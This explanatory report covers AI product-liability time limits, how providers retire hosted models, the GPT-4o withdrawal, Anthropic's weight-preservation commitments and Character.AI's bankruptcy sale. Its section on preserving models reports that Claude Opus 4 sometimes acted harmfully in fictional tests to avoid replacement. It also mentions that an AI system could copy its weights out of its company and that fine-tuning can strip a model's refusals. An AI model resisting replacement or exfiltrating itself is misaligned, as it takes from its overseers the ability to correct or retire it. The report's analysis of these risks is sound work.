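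The Court disagreed on 26 March 2026 and upheld the cut-off. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026) gives as the main reason that people with a progressive illness can sue while it is still developing. Starting a case stops the ten years from running out, and the Directive allows member states to let people return for more compensation if they get worse. The Court also thought it likely that a progressive illness would become definitively apparent within ten years.

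The Court ruled that the three years start when the damage is definitively apparent and the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who the producer is, regardless of how the illness develops afterwards. It rejected a test based on when the illness stabilises as too vague, since a progressive illness might not stabilise until the patient dies. According to Linklaters, a law firm that welcomed the judgment, the Court also said that strict liability needs limits so that manufacturers can get insurance and keep developing new technology, and so that rising safety standards do not leave them liable indefinitely.

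The facts suited the Court's reasoning, since LF was diagnosed in 2008 and the ten-year period ended sometime between then and March 2013, depending on when the vaccine went on the market. Tulibacka is puzzled that she waited so long to sue. Even under Medina's rule, LF might have sued too late. If a court accepted the expert's date of September 2016, the three-year period would have ended in September 2019, nine months before she sued, unless something had paused it.

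The judgment offers less support for a ten-year cut-off when an illness stays hidden. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the Court of Justice, ruled against Switzerland for barring claims over an asbestos cancer that appeared decades after the exposure. McCann FitzGerald's *When does the Clock Start?* explains that the Court of Justice treated such illnesses as different from LF's. The new Directive's 25-year limit would help many people with such illnesses, though Tulibacka notes that some products may cause diseases that take even longer to appear.

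Courts will probably read the new three-year rule the same way, because its wording is very similar. The time to sue could then run out while a harm from a chatbot is still getting worse. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a user with depression in May 2029 and links it to a defective chatbot. If the user knew about the defect by then, the time to sue ends in May 2032, even if the depression gets worse until 2034.

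Tulibacka suggests letting people protect their claims by notifying the company while an injury is still developing. For AI products, such a notice could also require the company to keep the relevant logs, which it might otherwise delete after six months.

### Aircraft and replaced parts

American lawyers call a final cut-off a statute of repose, and the rules vary by state. Texas bars most product claims 15 years after the sale, while California has no general cut-off for products. In Washington state, a company can escape liability by showing that the harm came after the product's "useful safe life", which courts presume to be 12 years unless someone proves otherwise.

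Congress set a national time limit on claims over small aircraft in the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. American production had fallen from almost 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to around 1,000 a year in the early 1990s, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits over planes that were decades old. The Act bars most claims against a manufacturer once 18 years have passed since it delivered the aircraft. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats, unless they were flying a scheduled passenger service.

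Each new or replacement part gets its own 18 years, but only for harm that the part causes. If a manufacturer delivered a plane in 1996 and a mechanic fitted a new fuel pump in 2010, claims over the original wings ended in 2014, but claims over the pump can continue until 2028. In 2000 a federal appeals court treated a helicopter's flight manual as a part, so if the manufacturer changed or deleted a warning, a new 18-year period could start for accidents that the change caused.

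A similar rule for AI would give more time to people hurt by minor updates. In the earlier example of the gas program, a faulty update in November 2038 left people only fourteen months to claim. If each update had its own ten-year limit, they could claim until November 2048. Adding valve controls would no longer extend liability for an unrelated fault in the old pressure warnings.

It would work best for components that engineers can replace separately, such as a filter, a database or the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. These instructions are like a flight manual, because changing a sentence can make the whole system less safe. The provider could record which version of each component was running, as aircraft mechanics record the parts they fit.

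The model itself is harder to divide. Retraining can change all of its weights at once, so no one can identify a separate new part. A court could treat the retrained model as entirely new, but the company would then face a new claim period for faults that the old model also had. Some failures also come from a combination of old and new parts, such as a new scaffold that lets an old model take a dangerous action. The rule also would not help people hurt by a missing update, because the company has not replaced anything.

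The aircraft law has exceptions that are relevant to AI. People can still sue after 18 years if they were outside the aircraft when it hurt them, if they were patients on board for emergency treatment, or if the manufacturer concealed certain safety information from the aviation regulator. Just as a person on the ground did not choose to fly in an old plane, a patient usually can't choose which program analyzes their X-ray or find out how old the program is.

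### Proposals in the United States and Britain

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would give people injured by AI four years to sue. The four years would start when the person discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Courts could pause the period for children and others who are legally unable to sue for themselves. The bill's section on time limits includes no final cut-off, so a patient would still have four years from discovery even if the tool was ten years old when it misread their X-ray.

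The bill would also cover lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* warns that this raises questions of fairness, since companies could not have planned for it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is passed first.

British law still follows the EU's 1985 rules, including the ten-year cut-off. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is considering reforms, including whether repeated software updates cause difficulties with the cut-off date, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Law Commission's *Product liability* announces a consultation on proposals close to the new EU rules that would start a new period after a producer substantially modifies a product and allow 25 years for hidden harm. Osborne Clarke expects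 a final report in October 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law. Until then, British courts can take the *Sanofi* judgment into account but do not have to follow it, though Dilworth expects them to reach the same conclusions.

### Do the reasons for a cut-off hold for AI?

One reason to limit how long people can claim is that evidence disappears. After 15 years, a factory may have closed and its engineers may have died, so the company cannot show that it built the product properly. Evidence about software can last much better, because an expert can rerun an old X-ray on a saved copy of the AI tool that read it. It is harder to reconstruct a chatbot conversation or a radiologist's reasons for ignoring a warning.

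Under the Directive, a court can order the company to disclose surviving evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume this if the product lacked the logging features the law required. But neither presumption applies if the product kept logs and the company lawfully deleted them after six months. It seems wrong for that company to rely on lost evidence as a reason to end claims. Lawmakers could apply the cut-off only to claims against companies that keep a basic record of each use until that date.

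Another reason for the ten-year limit is that it would be unfair to judge old products by new standards. The recitals justify the limit partly on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise. This argument works well for a company that sold a program in 2028 and cannot reach the copies, but poorly for a provider that hosts the same model in 2040, because the provider can update or withdraw the model and chooses each day to keep supplying it. Even without a cut-off, the Directive gives companies some protection, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

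The need for insurance is a stronger argument, and AI may add to its force. A fault in a hosted model can injure thousands of people in the same week, so an insurer could face all the claims at once. Insurers can reduce the uncertainty by covering only claims made during the policy year and setting a new price each year. But an insurer may then refuse to renew the policy just after a serious fault is discovered, when the company most needs cover.

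Very late claims cost less than their size suggests. With interest at 5% a year, a company can cover a €1 million claim due in 25 years by setting aside about €295,000 today. This makes a long claim period more affordable, but it also gives the company less reason to be careful now to avoid such a distant claim.

The main argument against a cut-off is that the injured person has to bear the loss. A tool could make the same mistake on two patients a month apart, and only one of them would have a claim. National law may offer another route. In *Sanofi*, the Court confirmed that people can sue for a company's wrongful conduct, such as keeping a product on the market after learning that it is unsafe. A provider whose monitoring data showed a rise in missed tumours would be an obvious defendant. But the patient would have to find out what the company knew and prove fault without relying on the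 Directive, and time limits vary by country.

A cut-off could also make companies less careful, because they would no longer pay for the harm their old products cause. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok tested the effect of the aircraft law in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) and found that planes had fewer accidents once they were more than 18 years old. Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. This is good evidence that ending liability does not always increase accidents, but it applies poorly to hosted AI. A pilot can inspect a plane or decide not to fly, but a patient cannot inspect an X-ray tool, and often only the provider can repair it.

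For a hosted model with good logs, then, the most convincing reason left for a cut-off is that companies and insurers need liability to end at some point. The period before the cut-off could start when the model is withdrawn instead of when it is released. Suppose the company in the example withdraws its X-ray tool in September 2043. If the ten years started then, the patient whose tumour the tool missed in November 2038 could claim, and the company's liability would still end in September 2053. Nobody would know the final date while the tool was in use, but the company could set it at any time by withdrawing the tool.

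If the claim period for downloaded software started when the company's control ended, companies would have a reason to shut down their update systems early. Lawmakers could prevent this by starting the period no earlier than the end of required support. If the company never had a way to update the copies or collect their logs, the older arguments about lost evidence and changing standards still largely apply, and a cut-off counted from release is easier to defend.

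## What does a company owe when it retires a model?

When a company retires a hosted model, every product and person using it loses access on the same day. The company's own policies mostly determine what it owes them. Large providers usually give businesses two to six months' notice, while people who use a chatbot directly may get only two weeks. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models, but it has not promised to let anyone use them.

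### Why companies retire models

A hosted model takes up expensive chips even when few people use it. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. If a company needs ten servers to offer each model reliably, twenty old models take up 200 servers, even if each has only a few thousand users. Engineers also have to keep the old models working whenever the company changes its hardware or software.

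Each extra model also needs customer support, testing and safety monitoring, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out. In a 2026 email to developers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was retiring older models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

### How much notice do companies give?

The table compares the policies of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The Google and Microsoft policies date from May 2026.

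| Company | Normal notice | Exceptions | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | None stated for publicly released models | The model works until the retirement date |
| OpenAI | At least six months | Three months for specialised and image models; as little as two weeks for previews; possibly less for safety or legal reasons | Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown |
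| Google | No minimum stated; the date follows the release of the next stable version | None stated | New users lose access one month before the end |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 30 days for previews; less for security or legal reasons | New customers lose access after 12 months; no extensions |

Companies can depart from these policies. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model, on 14 January 2027. Both appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice, but OpenAI gave three. The announcement does not mention a safety or legal reason for the shorter period.

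The next table shows how long several models were, or will be, available.

| Model and service | Released | Retirement date | Time available | Notice of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's API | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's API | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google | February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months | About three months |
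| GPT-5, OpenAI's API | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | Six months |
| GPT-5, Microsoft | August 2025 | 6 February 2027 | 18 months | Set at launch |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version), OpenAI's API | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | Three months |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days |

The same model can last longer with one host than with another. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule keeps GPT-5 running eight weeks longer than OpenAI does, but it ended GPT-4o on 1 October 2026, more than three months earlier than OpenAI. Models' lives also appear to be getting shorter. The schedule gives GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about 18 months each, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 12.

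OpenAI can retire models from ChatGPT much sooner than from the API. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, but developers can use it through the API until April 2027.

These periods are short compared with the five years for which the Cyber Resilience Act may require a developer to support an app. If each model lasts 16 months after adoption, the developer will have to switch models at least three times in those five years.

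### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured users of ample notice before any future retirement.

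OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It said that newer models now had more personality and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

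If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% of them would still be 100,000 people. The 0.1% figure may also understate demand for GPT-4o, because free users could not select it after its return.

Users objected to losing GPT-4o for practical and emotional reasons. Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025 in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o, for example at work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". In many posts, users also complained that OpenAI had taken away a choice they had paid for.

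Wu examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted to keep or regain access to the model. Another 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice or a better replacement. About 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

Neither study can show what a typical ChatGPT user wanted, because both used posts with the protest hashtag. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts. Wu used an AI model to classify posts and had checked the reliability of only part of the classification. Even so, the demands suggest that a clear explanation and more notice would have addressed some of the complaints for much less than the cost of running GPT-4o indefinitely.

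*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual changes, a published schedule and a short period in which users can try both models. In August 2025 most users got none of these. Before the final retirement, subscribers could compare GPT-4o with its successors for months, but they got only 15 days' notice of the date.

### What does it cost to change models?

Many developers replace a retired model only after it has stopped working. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date, though some may not have been using the model by then. In a sample of late changes, reviewers classed 40% as repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up.

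Some failures were hard to notice. One program for identifying dog breeds gave a default answer whenever it hit an error, so after its model disappeared it labeled every dog a golden retriever.

Longer notice seems to help developers make changes on time. They made 89% of changes late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13% when OpenAI gave a year for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building AI assistants. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late change by more than 60%. However, the comparison covers only 13 retirements, and developers had to rewrite code to leave the Assistants API, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. For one OpenAI preview model, 97% of changes came late despite six months' notice.

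The code is often easy to change. Simple applications needed a median of six new lines, though applications with fine-tuned models needed 693. Testing can take far more work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, has to change models roughly every 12 months across more than a dozen products, and explains how it replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month.

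The team compared possible replacements on accuracy, refusals to answer, style, speed, price and availability in six regions. Two models failed because they could not reliably produce answers in the required format. The team chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, for most work. Its accuracy on questions about customer-service documents was about 10 percentage points higher than the old model's, and it was faster and cheaper. Verint could not have known before testing that the forced change would improve the product.

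Researchers often need the original model to repeat an experiment, even if a better one exists. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 uses of specific models across 5,242 papers. In 42% of cases, the model's actual or planned retirement date fell before the paper's publication or within two years after it. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after its retirement. The study used a version of GPT-4o to find the model names in the papers, and OpenAI will retire that version in January 2027.

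*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available about two months after the researchers finished their measurements. Researchers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by keeping their own copies. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes a collection of AI-written texts, says its researchers missed their chance to sample the original GPT-3 and calls that model "probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have the weights, but researchers can't use the model unless the company makes it available.

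### Anthropic's promise and Claude Opus 3

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. It also promised to write a report on each model at retirement and to interview the model about its development and use. The interviewers record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but Anthropic did not promise to act on them.

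Anthropic tried interviewing Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its own retirement. The model's answers were mostly neutral but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a page of advice on changing models.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of the Claude website and, on request, through the API. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to publish the model's essays weekly for at least three months. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that staff would review the essays but not edit them, and would block one only for a strong reason.

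Anthropic made no commitment to do the same for other models. It retired seven more between February and November 2026, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its promise to preserve weights covers all seven, but customers have no right to use them.

Other large providers do not appear to have made a similar public promise. Kim's comparison of the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mentions weight preservation only for Anthropic, and the retirement policies of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not include it. These companies may still keep old weights, but customers and courts cannot rely on their doing so.

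### Four reasons to preserve models

Anthropic gave four reasons for its commitments: safety, users, research and the possible welfare of the models. The safety reason comes from tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it sometimes behaved dangerously when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes models will resist retirement less if it handles the process in a way they find less concerning.

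The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *On model weight preservation* that if a company must adopt policies to avoid provoking an AI system, it should never have released that system. Preservation may also do little to prevent resistance, since Claude Opus 4 resisted most when its replacement had different values, and storing the old weights would not change the replacement's values. Preservation might still reduce the risk a little at low cost, but companies would still need to train models to accept shutdown.

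Anthropic also wants to reduce the loss to users who value a particular model. Haggstrom accepts the commercial case but thinks the attachment to GPT-4o is misguided, because the model flattered people and could reinforce their prejudices. Stored weights do little for users unless the company runs the model again.

The research argument for preserving retired models is the least controversial. Scientists can learn how AI has changed by running the same tests on old and new models, and investigators can look for faults that nobody knew about when a model was in use. Outside researchers benefit only if the company gives them access, which Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights does not guarantee.

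Anthropic acknowledges that welfare is the most speculative reason. Nobody knows whether AI models have experiences that matter morally, though Haggstrom thinks the possibility deserves some precaution. But a model's answers in an interview are weak evidence of what it wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic accepts that the context and the model's trust in the company can bias them. It is also unclear whether storing a model that nobody runs would benefit it.

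Haggstrom's main argument against preservation is that some models may be too dangerous to keep. Companies have often discovered new abilities in a model months after its release. A stored model might prove capable of helping to build biological weapons, and a thief might steal its weights or an AI system might copy them out of the company. Anthropic's commitment has no stated exception for this case. A reader of Haggstrom's article suggested keeping such a model offline under maximum security so that researchers could study it, and then deleting it on a set date. That would preserve evidence for a while without requiring the company to guard a dangerous file forever.

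### Keeping weights, keeping access and keeping a model safe

Keeping a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The company also has to pay for security, but it does not need to keep chips ready to run the model.

Keeping a retired model available costs much more than storing its weights, because the company needs chips to run it and engineers to maintain them. The company can reduce the cost by accepting slower answers or limiting the number of users, and can offset it by charging more. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 3 through its API only on request, and OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity to some business customers after a shutdown.

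A model that stays available can become less safe to use, because attacks and scaffolds keep improving. A company that keeps a model running should therefore keep monitoring it, testing it and updating its defences. Anthropic set no end date for access to Claude Opus 3, but it did not promise continued testing or updates in its announcement. If a company can afford to run a model but not to maintain its protections, it would do better to store the weights and end general access.

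### Should a company keep an old model running when a safer one exists?

The case for retiring an old model is that it can keep harming people after the company knows how to build a better one. GPT-4o had already had a sycophancy problem in April 2025, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. Some of the people who most wanted to keep GPT-4o may have been those at greatest risk from it. VentureBeat reported that one critic saw the campaign to keep the model as evidence of a problem, because GPT-4o pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement.

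That argument goes too far if it means every objection is a symptom. People also protest when they lose a good tool, and some of Lai's posts described ordinary creative and professional work. A model that is safer on average may be worse at a particular task, or need a new cut-off, as the updated tuberculosis software did. Sudden withdrawal can also hurt people who rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

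Companies also have an interest in calling a retirement a safety measure when it saves them money. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement gave low use and better replacements as its reasons, not a danger to users. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-4o to developers, and will have done so for eleven months after removing it from ChatGPT. These sales make an urgent safety reason less plausible, though they don't prove that the model was safe for the public, since developers can add their own protections.

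A company should not have to run an old model indefinitely for users who prefer it. If the model poses a serious danger, the company should be able to withdraw it at once, with an explanation. If the replacement is only somewhat safer, the company could close the old model to new users, warn existing ones, and give them time to test the alternative. Microsoft already closes most models to new customers about six months before retiring them. Doing the same with chatbot models would keep new users from becoming attached to a model that is about to disappear.

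### What should survive retirement?

Evidence should last as long as people can bring claims, so the six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short. After a company retires a hosted model, an expert can rerun it on an old X-ray only if the company has kept the weights and the hospital has kept the image.

Weights alone may not be enough to reproduce a system's behavior. Wolfrath and colleagues point out that researchers also need the original instructions, the required answer format and settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API. A company should archive the software, filters, standing instructions and settings with the weights, and test that the archived system still runs.

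The company should also keep a contact for incident reports. A hospital may discover in 2033 that an X-ray tool retired in 2031 missed tumours in 2030. The company can no longer repair that tool, but its successor may have the same fault if the company trained both on the same data. The hospital's report could then protect patients who depend on the successor.

Developers whose products are built on the model need help before it is retired. Kim recommends that providers put warnings in the API's responses, because an email may go to a contractor who left years ago. Some developers learned of a retirement only from an error message. Customers also need time to run both models side by side. Microsoft aims to offer the replacement about 90 days before the old model is retired. For customers with reserved capacity, the target is only about 30 days.

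Some providers redirect customers to a new model automatically. Microsoft does this for many customers, who can choose to have the service stop instead. Google announced automatic routing for its Gemini 2.5 models on 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Redirection prevents an outage, which suits a tool that drafts emails. For a tool that helps diagnose patients, an error message may be safer than answers from a model the hospital has never tested.

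Customers with fine-tuned models need the most time, since they have to train and test a new version. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as the models they came from, so models fine-tuned from GPT-4o will stop working in January 2027. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until October 2027, a year after it retired the original.

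## Who is responsible when the company is gone or cannot reach the copies?

When an AI company fails, another company may take over its service without becoming bound by its promises to users or liable for past harm. A company that releases an open-weight model can warn people about a fault but cannot make them stop using the model. A longer legal period solves neither problem, because somebody still needs the money, the code or the access to carry out the duty.

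### Two products that lost their makers

The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave limited artificial vision to people with an inherited eye disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images through a small wearable computer to electrodes on the retina. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, Second Sight began to phase out the product in 2019, and more than 350 people had received the implant by the time the company ran into severe financial trouble.

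*Bionic eyes* reports that one user, Jeroen Perk, lost his artificial vision in November 2020 when his wearable computer broke and the company, Second Sight, gave him no support. Another user, Ross Doerr, complained that Second Sight had not contacted patients about its difficulties. The company had promised him lifetime support. In a recording played on the radio programme Science Friday, he said he had learned to read that as "the life of the company making the promise".

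In 2022 Second Sight merged with a business that made no eye implants. A merged company normally keeps its legal duties, such as reporting injuries to the FDA. But as Sandberg points out in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, upgrades and replacements stopped, so patients and their doctors had to manage with the parts they had.

Moxie, a talking robot for children, failed much faster. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* and Gizmodo reported that it cost $799 and needed a constant connection to an AI service that its maker, Embodied, paid for. In December 2024, Embodied's main investor withdrew from a funding round and the company closed. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that Embodied expected every robot to stop working, probably within days. The company promised only to try to refund some recent orders.

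Former Embodied engineers then helped produce OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run the robot from a home computer. The owner has to install it, pay another company for the AI model, and check that the answers suit a child. Parents who managed this took over running and supervising the robot, but for everyone else its operation and supervision ended.

European law deals with parts of this problem. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that is closing to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand. Parents would then have some warning, but the servers would still need funding. The AI Act requires each member state to arrange for a bankrupt provider's technical documents to stay available to the authorities for the full ten years. This requirement does not cover usage logs, which an injured person may need more than the technical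 documents.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. It has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a US Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Several families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children had harmed or killed themselves after using the chatbots. The chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on legal and regulatory problems, among others, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

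American bankruptcy law allows a company to sell its assets free of existing claims, and Character.AI announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it would seek such a sale. A buyer will usually pay more for a business without its lawsuits. The people with claims then share the proceeds with the company's other creditors.

The leading bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two companies signed on 16 November. In it, Character.AI made promises about user consent and age checks that would expire when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without new consent and clearing the buyer of liability for users' earlier conversations.

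On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chat histories, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have had to follow the existing privacy policy or delete data on request, and could have resold the data. Yet Character.AI had told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale. They also argued that the platform could not change owners without the safeguards in state chatbot laws, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

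Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should also pause the sale of the models, because the company might have trained them on data it had no right to use. By then, Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of user data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's auction in early December with a bid worth over $32 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says adult users will keep their accounts and chat histories under the new owner, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer. Disney is to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, so the terms could still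 change.

If the court approves the liability terms in the November contract, the new owner will take over the service and any legal duties of running a chatbot, while the bankrupt company will remain liable for earlier harm. The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's payment brings the total to $44.7 million, which is less than the company's debts even before bankruptcy costs. Families who win their cases may therefore recover only part of what a court awards, unless an insurer or another defendant pays the rest.

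Leaving out the minors' data protects their privacy but could put evidence at risk. Their chats may be the best record of what the chatbots told them, and the company holding them will soon have no business to run. The court could have an independent custodian hold the relevant records until the lawsuits end.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Each download of an open-weight model is a complete copy that works without the provider. People compress these models to run on smaller computers, fine-tune them, combine them with other models, and publish the results under new names.

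In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew a model called WizardLM-2 about a day after releasing it, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic answers. By then other people had copies and had put them back online. A provider can sometimes end a user's licence, but only if it can identify the user, and a lawsuit doesn't delete the file from anyone else's computer.

Old open-weight models can stay in use for many years. In 2025, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, still had tens of millions of downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. This is not a count of users, because many of the downloads come from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly, and the count excludes copies that run offline. A company that has tested an open-weight model has little reason to change it. Verint, for example, replaced Claude 3 Haiku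 with an open-weight model, and nobody can force it to stop using that model.

The provider can still do several useful things:

- post a warning on the download page, and email users who registered
- publish corrected weights, or a filter to run beside the model
- correct the documentation, for instance by withdrawing a recommended use
- report incidents that it hears about, and pass reports on to other users

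These tasks cost little, and a provider could reasonably keep doing them for as long as it exists. EU law already requires some of them. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report incidents even if the model is free to download, although it exempts other open-source models from much of its documentation requirements.

The provider cannot see how people use the model, collect their logs, install a fix for them or stop a dangerous use. If 100,000 organisations run a faulty model, and each year 40% of those still using it switch to the corrected version, about 7,800 (100,000 × 0.6^5) would still have the fault after five years. The real number could be higher, because organisations that never update would make up a growing share of those still using the faulty version.

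Fixes work best for accidental errors because users want those corrected, as a hospital does when its X-ray tool misses tumours. They do little against misuse. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software will keep a version that does it, and people can often remove a model's refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning. For abilities that could cause severe harm, the provider's last real chance to act is before release.

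Monitoring and record-keeping fall mostly to the organisations that run the model, and organisations that modify it may also become liable as manufacturers. The Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product. Someone who downloads a free model and is hurt by its advice may have nobody to claim compensation from.

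### Agents that nobody is watching

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for its owner, such as sending emails or buying goods, often without asking each time. It can keep acting after the owner has lost interest, changed jobs or died. A shopkeeper might set up an agent to order stock and answer customers, then close the shop. The agent still has its passwords, and the monthly bill is still charged to a bank card the shopkeeper has forgotten. When the provider retires the model behind the agent, the warning goes to an inbox nobody reads. If the provider automatically switches customers to another model, the agent starts running on one the shopkeeper never tested.

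The agent needs a model, a computer to run on, and access to other services. Cutting off any of these can stop it, so the model's provider, the hosting company and the shop's bank all have some control over it. But none of them can easily tell an abandoned agent from one that is quietly doing its job.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain proposed in 2024 that agents should have a standard way to wind down after a certain number of actions, length of time or amount of impact. Some services already have rules like this for simpler programs. GitHub, which hosts software projects, turns off a public project's scheduled tasks when the project has had no activity for 60 days. The certificates that prove a website's identity also expire. New ones have been limited to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

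Most websites now renew their certificates automatically, however, so a renewal shows that a computer is still running but not that anyone is looking after the site. Letting an agent click "renew" itself would also defeat the purpose of renewal. A person should have to confirm that they still want the agent and review what it has done recently. The interval between renewals could be short for an agent that can spend money and longer for one that only sorts files.

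A sudden stop can also do harm if the agent is watching for a gas leak or reminding a patient to take medicine. Such an agent should first alert a second contact, then hand over its task or switch to a safe, limited mode. Its passwords and payment rights should also expire, because someone could restart a stopped agent that still has them.

### Paying for the duties in advance

Other industries have ways to keep a duty alive after a company fails. Each protects something different.

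| Remedy | What it protects | Who pays first | Where others have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Compensation | The provider | Cars; lawyers in England and Wales |
| Money set aside in advance | Monitoring, repairs and storage of records | The provider | American landfill sites |
| Code and weights held by a third party | Repairs, access and evidence | Usually the customer | Business software |
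| A named successor | Continued service and monitoring | The successor, often with help from a levy | British energy supply |
| A compensation fund | Compensation | The whole industry, or taxpayers | Vaccines in the United States |

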